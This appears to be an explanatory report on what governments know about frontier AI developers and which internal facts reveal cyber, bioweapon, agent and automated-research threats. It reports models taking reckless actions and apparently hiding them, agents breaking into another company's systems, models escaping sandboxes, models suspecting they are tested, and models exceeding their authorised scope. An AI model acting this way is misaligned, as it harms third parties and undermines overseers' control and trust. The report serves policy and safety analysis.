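# What governments know about their own AI companies, and the threats to citizens that this knowledge could reveal

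## What do governments see of an AI company's work, and what stays inside?

A few companies train the world's most capable AI models. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training on large amounts of text and other data. Nobody writes that behaviour line by line, so a developer learns what a new model can do largely by testing and using it. Governments learn less of this, and later, mostly from the developer itself. The information gap is the difference between what a developer knows about its systems and what the state knows.

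A frontier model is among the most generally capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A model loses the label as more capable ones appear, even if the model itself hasn't changed. In May 2026, the five major American developers were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

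### One model from plan to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic began using in early 2026, is a convenient model to follow. Anthropic described its development in a system card, the document in which a developer reports on a model's training, tests and risks. Nearly everything outsiders know about the model's early history comes from that account, which the company wrote afterwards for publication.

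The developer first plans the training run and decides how much training compute to use, meaning the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training the model. Compute measures the amount of training well but is a poor guide to how the model will turn out. Lawmakers use it to decide which models their rules cover, partly because a company can estimate it before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. During planning, the developer knows the run's size, timing and purpose, while outsiders usually know none of these. Developers have a commercial reason to keep this information private. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists early knowledge of a new training run among the things a competitor could exploit.

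People outside the company can learn only a little about a model from its training. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Website owners can see when the company's crawler visits, but they can infer little from this about the resulting model. Workers on outside data platforms, who compare answers and try to provoke bad behaviour, also see small parts of the process. Anthropic's staff see much more. They save "snapshots" of the model at various points in training, and in this case the early signs already pointed to very strong general capabilities.

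Some of those versions have no safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking forbidden actions, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. They don't remove the model's underlying abilities. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and use them, among other things, to find out what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

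An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A driving examiner similarly checks whether a candidate can park and whether he tends to slow down near a school. Anthropic ran automated tests and trials that measured how much the model helped people with a task, brought in outside experts, and compared snapshots of the model to see how the results were changing. It also gave external groups, including government organisations, access to the model to test for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Officials normally get their first direct look at a new model through this kind of pre-release access.

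By then the developer knows more than its test scores show. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that staff could no longer learn much from them, so the company relied more on trends and on the impressions of employees who had used the model. Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview fell short of its capability threshold for automated research, a preset level of dangerous ability that requires extra precautions. It also admitted to oversights, found late in the process, that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. Because some of this knowledge is in employees' heads, a government that received every test result would still lack part of it.

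Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model to the public. Anthropic worried that Mythos Preview could damage the company's own computer systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

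In a passage reposted as *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, Anthropic writes that its staff then came to use the model "quite broadly", often with wider permissions and less human involvement than it had allowed earlier models. On rare occasions the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and a few times earlier versions seemed to hide having done so. The Institute for Security and Technology notes in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that, by Anthropic's own account, the most concerning behaviour emerged only during monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review. The company therefore learned some of the most important facts about its model by using it internally, when few people outside could have learned them.

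Anthropic formally announced the model in a limited preview, offering it to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity only. It limited access because tests had shown that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic also published a system card, its first for a model it was not putting on general sale. The card mentions an April revision of the company's safety policy, so it was published at least five weeks after internal use began.

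General release, usually the next step, lets many more people observe the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors, none of which requires the company's cooperation. Outsiders still see only the version on sale, with its safeguards on, through an interface that limits and records what they do. The developer sees how all its customers use the model, and it still has the earlier snapshots and the versions without safeguards.

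Public models tend to come in distinct versions because customers want a product that doesn't change unexpectedly, and each new version gives outsiders a reason to reassess the model. Companies have less reason to keep internal models stable. Kwon and Casper point out that engineers can keep retraining these models, connecting them to other systems and splitting them into variants, without any natural point at which to stop and reassess them. Outsiders' knowledge of a developer is therefore most current just after a release and becomes outdated from then on.

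### Why use inside the company matters most

Of all these steps, outsiders see least of internal deployment, when the model is already fully at work. The maker of Mythos Preview chose to publish a system card, but it came out at least five weeks after internal use began. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own use may have nothing to announce for months. Where the law requires reports on internal use, as in California, they come in quarterly summaries, so the first one can reach officials about three months after that use began.

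The AI system a company uses internally also often differs from its public one, even when both have the same weights. According to Kwon and Casper, companies run helpful-only versions for research, and they may let an internal system read the company's private code, write to experimental code and launch training runs. A public chatbot can do none of this on its maker's servers. Employees with the right permissions can rewrite the standing instructions that steer the internal system, or connect it to other AI systems that then call on each other with little human supervision. The rules are looser because the users are known staff in an environment the company controls, while the public product is open to anonymous strangers. Restricting access this way lowers the risk of misuse by outsiders, but it does less to prevent harm from a careless or malicious employee, or from a model that does something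 nobody asked for.

Internal use also shapes later models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the company's Claude models as taking a very active part in designing their successors, and Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figure of a fourfold average gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview. Higher output per employee does not necessarily speed up AI progress by the same factor. But if internal models speed up research by anything like that much, a government that watches only released products sees the results of decisions the company made some time earlier.

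Researchers define internal deployment differently. Kwon and Casper count only systems available exclusively within the organisation that developed them. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. The wider definition fits the practical concern better, because under the narrow one Mythos Preview stopped being an internal deployment once the first partner had access, even though Anthropic's engineers could keep using it as before.

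### The public bodies on the other side

In the United States the main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reports the change and lists the center's tasks. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name probably changed between that order and 12 October, when the new name appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move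 to White House*.

The centre's work has stayed largely the same under its new name. The tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match those of June 2025 almost word for word, and for now "super intelligence" covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, and all five major American developers had agreed to give it early access. Its resources are modest, with a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI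 Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on 8 November.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, leads classified testing. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, the NSA's director decides which frontier models have cyber capabilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". The order also told agencies to design a voluntary scheme through which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Developers could ask for a ruling on a model still under development, but the 30 days count back from when the model leaves the company, regardless of when internal use begins. If Mythos Preview went to its partners when the system card came out, a 30-day window would have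 opened in March at the earliest, after Anthropic's staff had started working with the model.

The Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) is a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported his appointment on 4 October. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, so they would be due about the start of February 2027 if the count began on 4 October. One of its priorities is how companies should report incidents.

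The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models and has roughly eight times CAISI's budget. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. The Act's obligations for these developers took effect in August 2025.

### Whose companies are they?

OpenAI and Anthropic are domestic companies for the US government. They have their headquarters and most of their senior staff in the United States and make their main decisions there, within reach of American courts and agencies. California and New York have also passed their own laws. For every other government, these companies are foreign, and the early part of a model's lifecycle takes place largely abroad.

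The European Union's power over foreign AI companies comes mainly from its market. A developer that wants European customers has to follow European rules, often through a local company. For example, Anthropic Ireland is the provider of Anthropic's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area. The EU's power is strongest once a model goes on sale. Kwon and Casper interpret the AI Act as covering some systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but developers owe their detailed model reports when they place a model on the European market. The rules are much harder to apply to a model that only engineers in San Francisco use.

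Britain has relied more on technical skill and consent. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave both UK AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. So a foreign government can see material from inside a company if the company agrees. States with neither a large market nor a testing institute depend on what developers publish and what allies pass on. They should not count on CAISI to take their side, because its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

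The United States is also an outsider when the developer is Chinese. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, without any agreement, because Z.ai had published the weights for anyone to download. CAISI's testers had the finished model, but not what Z.ai had learned while training it or from using it before June 2026.

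## Why would a state need to know more than the companies publish?

Governments let companies keep most of their secrets, and usually rightly. Officials can check that a soft drink is safe without knowing its recipe. The fact that AI companies know more than the state therefore doesn't by itself justify demanding information from them. Anyone who wants the state to know more has to show what officials would do with the information, and why they couldn't do it with what is already published. The arguments differ in strength and in how much access they would justify, from a short confidential report to inspectors based at the company.

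### The duty to protect life

One argument starts from a state's duty to its citizens to take reasonable steps against serious threats to their lives. Officials can act only against threats they know about, and some of the facts that would reveal a threat from a frontier model exist only inside the company that trained it. So the state must try to get those facts.

European judges have made the opening premise law under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The leading case, *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), concerned a London teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. School staff met the police five times in the spring of 1987. In March 1988 the teacher shot and wounded Ahmet and killed his father.

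The Osman family complained that the police had failed to protect them. Under the judgment, which the legal database lagen.nu reproduces, a state breaches Article 2 in such a case if its authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone else's crime, and failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have prevented it. The judges rejected the British government's argument that a breach should require gross negligence or wilful disregard. The family still lost, because the judges could not identify any point at which the police should have recognised a threat to the Osmans' lives. A psychiatrist had examined the teacher three times without finding mental illness.

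The duty also covers risks that a state "ought to have known" about, so a government can't always avoid it by never asking questions. *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* (Stoyanova, 2020) describes this as a negligence standard, in which judges compare what the state did with what a diligent state would have done. Judges also look at how well the authorities assessed the risk, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025). But officials who neither knew nor ought to have known about a risk have no duty to take preventive measures. A company's warning can therefore create a legal duty that the state didn't have before, which gives a cautious official some reason not to ask for warnings.

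The Osman test in its original form covers few of the risks from AI. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes Lord Phillips, an English judge, who called the test's threshold "a very high degree of risk". A small chance that a future model will help someone attack an unknown hospital falls well short of that, because nobody can name the victim and the danger isn't immediate.

The European Court of Human Rights' rulings on dangerous industries fit better. A state that authorises a dangerous activity must reduce the risk to a reasonable minimum through rules and adequate control. The rules must cover licensing, operation and supervision, and include procedures for finding faults. Stoyanova explains that this duty applies all the time and doesn't depend on an identified victim. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the court ruled against Italy over decades of illegal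 dumping and burning of waste. It held that the state had to protect residents even without scientific certainty about the pollution's precise effects on each person's health, an approach to cause and effect that Heri (2025) calls risk-based. It also told Italy to set up independent monitoring and a public information platform. However, that pollution already existed and Italian officials had identified the municipalities it affected, whereas many of the dangers people fear from frontier models are still forecasts. It is also an open question whether judges would treat training such a model as a dangerous activity.

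The United States isn't a party to the Convention, and its Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution generally gives citizens no right to state protection from private violence. The duty is therefore mainly political in the country where most leading developers work. European governments have a legal duty, but it requires only measures within their powers, and they have little power over a laboratory in California.

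### Companies' reasons to keep bad news to themselves

A second argument is that a developer earns more if customers, investors and regulators believe its models are safe, and it decides what to publish about its own tests. It will therefore tend to soften or omit the worst evidence, and a state that relies on its published accounts will underestimate the danger.

Cigarette makers behaved much as this argument predicts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) retells their history as a lesson for AI. By 1954 outside researchers had published strong evidence of harm, including a study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. That year the manufacturers paid for public statements stressing uncertainty while privately funding research that confirmed the danger. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required a one-line warning on the packet, after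 companies had lobbied against anything stronger. Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to share their evidence. In 1998 the four largest settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, agreeing to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

Tobacco is an imperfect comparison for AI because doctors outside the industry were able to study smokers, while nobody outside a developer can study a model that only its own engineers use. With tobacco, the state's problem was more a well-funded campaign to cast doubt on the facts than a lack of them.

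PFOA, a chemical DuPont used to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia, is a closer comparison in this respect. Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately about information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. According to the complaint the EPA filed in 2004, DuPont had known since 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and later found the chemical in local drinking water, but didn't report either finding at the time. The EPA got company documents in 2001 from a lawyer who was suing DuPont. In December 2005 DuPont settled without admitting liability, agreeing to pay a civil penalty of $10.25 million and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects.

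Over the years from 1981 to 2001, the $16.5 million comes to about $0.8 million a year, a small sum for a company of DuPont's size. The law clearly required DuPont to report throughout that period, but the EPA had no routine way to find out that it hadn't, so compliance depended on the honesty of people who had a reason to stay silent.

Bommasani and colleagues say they don't mean to equate the motives of AI companies with those of tobacco and oil firms, and they note that many developers have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview included reckless behaviour by the model and oversights by its own staff, which a company determined to hide problems would have left out. A developer may even profit from publishing alarming test results, because they show how capable its model is. The motive argument therefore doesn't establish that any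 particular company is hiding something, but it matters because an outsider who reads a reassuring report can't tell whether the company had nothing to hide or left out the bad parts.

### What an early warning is worth

Even honest publication may come too late if it follows weeks of internal use, as it did with Mythos Preview. Defences take time to put in place. A hospital has to test and install a software fix, and a government has to hire people who understand the threat. Winter and Bullock stress in *Radical Optionality* that institutions take so long to build that a state which waits for certainty may have no time left to prepare. A state therefore benefits from learning of a danger before publication if the developer already knows about it and defenders can use the extra time.

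How much a state gains from knowing more depends on the numbers. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 5% chance that the next generation of models will bring a dangerous jump in the ability to attack computer systems. If the jump comes, it does $10 billion of damage to an unprepared country and $4 billion to a prepared one. Preparing costs $0.5 billion whether or not the jump comes.

Without a report, a state has to decide based only on the 5% chance of a jump. If it prepares, it spends $500 million and still expects $200 million of damage (5% of $4 billion), for a total of $700 million. If it does nothing, it expects $500 million of damage (5% of $10 billion). Doing nothing costs less on average, so a rational state leaves itself open to a danger it knows about. Preparing would prevent $6 billion of damage if a jump happened, so it is worth the $500 million cost only if the chance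 of a jump is above about 8% ($500 million divided by $6 billion).

If a perfect report arrives early, the state prepares only when the jump is coming. It then expects to lose 5% of $4.5 billion, or $225 million, which is $275 million less than it would expect to lose without the report.

Real warnings are less reliable. Let the report catch 80% of real jumps and raise a false alarm in 10% of the cases where no jump is coming. The expected loss then has three parts:

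- correct alarms, 4% of all cases, at $4.5 billion each: $180 million;
- false alarms, 9.5% of all cases, at $0.5 billion each: $47.5 million;
- missed jumps, 1% of all cases, at $10 billion each: $100 million.

The total is about $328 million, so even this flawed report is worth about $172 million. More than two-thirds of its alarms are false, but the state should still act on every one, because the chance of a jump is about 30% after an alarm, up from 5%.

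| What the state receives (invented figures) | Expected loss | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|
| No report | $500m | none |
| Perfect report, early | $225m | $275m |
| Report that catches 80%, with 10% false alarms, early | about $328m | about $172m |
| Perfect report, but preparing now cuts damage only to $7bn | $375m | $125m |
| Any report that comes too late to prepare | $500m | none |

Delay reduces a report's value as much as error does. A perfect report that arrives halfway through the useful period is worth less than a flawed one that arrives at the start. If false alarms occurred in more than about 46% of the cases without a jump, the state would do better to ignore the reports.

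The calculation also assumes that the defence works. If preparation saved nothing, even an excellent report would have no value for this purpose. A government that demands early warnings from developers but employs nobody who can act on them gets the burden of disclosure without the benefit. The example leaves out the harm a leak could do and the lessons investigators learn from a late report, which may help against the next attack.

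### Restraining what officials can't see

Some researchers care less about whether a state can withstand an attack than about whether it keeps the power to stop a dangerous project. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they one day wanted to. The argument is that governments may come to judge further development too dangerous, but some irreversible developments would make restraint practically impossible. Nobody can say in advance where those points of no return lie, so officials must be able to follow what developers are doing before a dangerous model exists.

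The second step is the best supported, because training a model takes far more chips than running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which fill large buildings that inspectors can find. The finished model can run on a few chips, and the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A company can delete its copy, but it can't prove to a suspicious foreign government that no other copy exists. Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, even if the company never releases it. He warns that if governments lack insight into the companies, a company could train and release such a model before officials knew it existed.

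A government can forbid all training above a set amount of compute without knowing anything about what the resulting models would do, so the claim that it can't restrain what it can't see is too strong if taken literally. Barnett's own proposal centres on such a limit. Officials would enforce it by tracking chips and monitoring data centres, so they would need information about hardware far more than test results.

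Knowing what goes on inside a company helps a government decide when to act and keep its action narrow. A government that knows only that something may be wrong has to stop everything or nothing. Barnett recommends, at a minimum, mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, with protection for whistleblowers, and mentions resident inspectors as a further option. He also concedes that evaluations often miss important abilities and that test scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. Better access would therefore improve officials' judgement, but they might still fail to recognise the point of no return when they reach it.

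Even if governments never want to halt AI development, they would need to know something about who is training what in order to slow it or require certain safety techniques. Barnett accepts that close monitoring matters less to governments content with lower assurance, such as those that rely on liability or companies' own safety reports.

### Who should decide

The democratic argument would hold even if the companies were careful and truthful. Decisions that may change everyone's life should be made by representatives whom citizens can vote out, and those representatives can't decide sensibly without the relevant facts. At present a few private companies hold those facts and make the decisions, so they should share the facts with the representatives.

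One of those companies, OpenAI, agrees. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI innovation. OpenAI is most concerned about AI systems that speed up the development of further AI. It writes that policymakers have "limited visibility" into this, and it wants developers to share their measurements with CAISI. This admission carries some weight because it invites scrutiny of OpenAI itself.

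OpenAI's plan would let elected representatives know more, but developers would still decide whether to release their models. The most capable models would have to go through a government evaluation before public release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks, which would suit a company that now has to follow several such laws.

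The democratic argument also has a gap, because secret reports to an executive agency inform the government of the day but not voters or most legislators. If only the administration knows what the most powerful systems can do, it is less accountable than before, unless legislators or courts can check how it uses that knowledge. The democratic argument therefore supports publishing whatever a company can safely publish and giving a legislative committee access to the rest, but it gives little support to a private understanding between a company and the White House.

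### The case for leaving companies alone

Companies already publish system cards and face pressure to prevent harm, and critics can argue that this is enough. A catastrophe would ruin a developer's reputation and expose it to lawsuits, and its customers can leave. Winter and Bullock grant that these incentives are strong and that companies' voluntary commitments partly reflect genuine concern. But the incentives work best where the harm falls on the developer's own customers. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack may never have bought anything from the developer, and a company under pressure to release before its rivals has a reason to do less to protect people who aren't its customers. Writing about human rights law in *Asserting the Right to Life*, Xenos observes that relying exclusively on industry's self-regulation has not prevented violations.

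Liability covers harm to people who never dealt with the company, but it works slowly. The tobacco companies settled 44 years after their 1954 campaign, and victims needed the companies' internal documents to make their case. Courts can also punish a wrong without fixing its cause. In 1988 a student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program that compromised 5% to 10% of the computers on the internet within a day. Bommasani and colleagues recount that he was convicted but the weaknesses he had exposed remained. Finally, a company can't pay for damage larger than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less when the possible harm is greatest.

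Publication has also been patchy. In a 2024 index that Bommasani and colleagues cite, major developers scored on average 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release. Those scores predate California's law on frontier models and may have improved since. But even a perfectly open company couldn't responsibly publish everything it knows. A detailed account of how a model breaks into hospital software would help attackers as much as the people who must repair it. The company can't responsibly put that account in a system card, but it can give it to a government in confidence, and the government needs it to protect the public.

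The complaint that reporting would slow innovation is harder to settle. Writing reports takes engineers away from building products, lawyers will want to review every sentence, and a rival could profit from a leaked training plan. Winter and Bullock judge, without measurements, that measures like theirs would place only "negligible burdens" on companies and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Bommasani and colleagues point to seat belts, which American carmakers once opposed and which, by an official estimate, have saved more than 8,900 lives a year without making the industry less competitive. But a reporting duty, unlike a seat belt, can grow every year, and its benefit is less well known. The burden is easiest to defend if the duty covers a handful of the largest developers, spares start-ups, and requires only facts that could change what an official does. In the invented example,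 the flawed report would not be worth having if producing and reading it cost more than about $172 million.

Another worry is that officials will react badly to what they learn. If a developer tells a defence ministry that its new model can break into foreign networks, the ministry may want to use the model before a rival gets one. Rival governments may notice this interest and speed up their own projects. Some people would welcome a state programme. Winter and Bullock cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States should eventually bar private companies from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) and run an "AGI Manhattan Project" itself.

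Keeping officials ignorant would no longer prevent this, at least in the United States, where the NSA already leads classified testing. A government that can't judge how far a rival has got may also assume the worst and race harder. Barnett suggests that states exchange some information about their data centres and their models' abilities, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But those two governments negotiated the inspections with each other, whereas a domestic reporting law gives a rival no assurance. Whether knowledge calms officials or tempts them probably depends on which agency receives it and what the law lets that agency do, such as using safety reports to build weapons or put pressure on a company.

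## Which facts inside a company would reveal which threats?

The first signs of different dangers appear in different parts of an AI company. One team tests a new model's hacking ability, another guards its weights, and neither necessarily sees what customers ask the model to do. An official who wants early warning therefore has to know which fact to ask for, who has it, and how soon it will be out of date.

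### Cyberattack

A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software could help an attacker shut down a hospital's computers or empty people's bank accounts. Nobody can install a fix for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. The earliest sign is a jump in the model's results on hacking tests run with its safeguards off, which the developer's evaluation team sees first.

The case with the clearest dates is OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of internal tests. Critical is the higher of two cybersecurity thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous abilities. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can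 find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards.

On 1 September OpenAI said Astra was its first model at this level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark (a standard test) of attacks on known flaws. Staff worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On that test, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and it broke through the defences of both.

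OpenAI published its first doubts within a day, so the public learned of them about as early as a regulator could have. It kept the details of the new flaws private and began reporting the two flaws from the benchmark to the software's maintainers.

That finding was soon out of date. By late October OpenAI had released a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, at one-tenth of Astra's price per token (the chunks of text that companies charge for), according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a third followed on 5 November, for vetted customers only. This third model had helped develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the core of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. If an agency had planned in September for one expensive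 model at this level, its plan was out of date eight weeks later.

Officials also need to know how well the safeguards hold. A high refusal rate alone shouldn't reassure them, because an attacker can try many times. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further filters and watches risky accounts more closely, so the true chance is probably much lower.

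### Help with biological or chemical weapons

A model could give a person or group the knowledge they lack to make a weapon that could poison a crowd or start an epidemic. The earliest sign of this threat comes from trials of "uplift", the difference a model makes to what people can do. A small team of specialists inside the company has the results, as do the outside experts the company hires.

Anthropic's second threshold in this field, CB-2, concerns help with novel weapons. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it fell short of CB-2. The company concluded the same about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, after giving teams demanding scientific projects to plan with the model's help. The blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos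 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but wants to know what higher number would have reversed it.

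A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, was more reassuring. In it, 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with the help of AI models from mid-2025 and some without. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of the others, so the trial found no significant uplift. If the two groups were about equal in size, those percentages correspond to four people and five, which is too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

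The two sets of findings are compatible. Hong and colleagues tested beginners on hands-on tasks, whereas Anthropic tested people planning on paper with a model more than a year newer. Practical skill may still be the obstacle for most would-be attackers. A health ministry would learn more from repeating the hands-on trial with a 2026 model than from another written test score, and a developer that had already run such a trial privately would have important evidence.

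Whether a model's safeguards are on matters as much as what the model knows. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). No customer or outside tester could have found this gap by using the public product. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict because of what it found. A statement that filters are in place can therefore be wrong for months, until an engineer checks every route to the model.

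Records of what people ask AI models come closest to revealing an actual plot. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development". Vaccine researchers ask some of the same questions as attackers, so these records don't prove intent. But they identify an account, which police or intelligence officers may be able to trace to a person if they learn of it before that person moves to another service.

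### AI agents acting outside their instructions

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It can harm people who have nothing to do with its task if it breaks into their computers to get what it needs. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Alignment researchers and security staff have the earliest signs of this threat. The researchers have the results of tests that tempt a model to overstep its limits, and the security staff have alerts from the software that monitors agents at work.

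After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of this kind, using its hardest hacking tasks and placing forbidden targets within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public version, went for those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI had no such figure to report before the break-in because it designed the test in response, and a reporting rule can only reveal facts that someone in the company has thought to look for.

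Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain, because outputs from Mythos 5.2 and its twin Fable 5.2 more often included suspicion of being tested than those from any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Logs of ordinary work inside the company are therefore better evidence than test scores, as long as the monitors catch the behaviour that matters. Charnock and colleagues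 mention a researcher who attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring for three weeks and found several new weaknesses.

A good result for one model is weak evidence about the next. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that before the end of the month OpenAI had shelved the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirms that the company was holding the model back until it met its safety standards. The earliest sign in this case was a test result for a model the public has never used, and that result could change again with the next round of training.

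### AI research done largely by AI

Faster research harms citizens indirectly, by bringing dangers sooner and leaving less time to prepare. If progress doubles in speed, defences that take a year to build have to cope with two years' worth of new capabilities. Barnett adds that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress just by running, without the enormous training runs that officials might detect. He also thinks companies will be especially tempted to build these models, because their danger is less obvious than that of models that can carry out attacks themselves.

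The earliest warning comes from how fast unreleased models are improving and how much of the research AI systems do. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Critics of the company now routinely cite that figure, as thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. However, Claude still worked under human supervision when it "led", and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A 26% share of tasks also needn't mean 26% of the progress, because the tasks that AI leads may be the easier ones. The rise is more informative than the level. At an even pace, the share grew by about 12 percentage points a quarter, so a quarterly report could be far out of date before the next one arrived.

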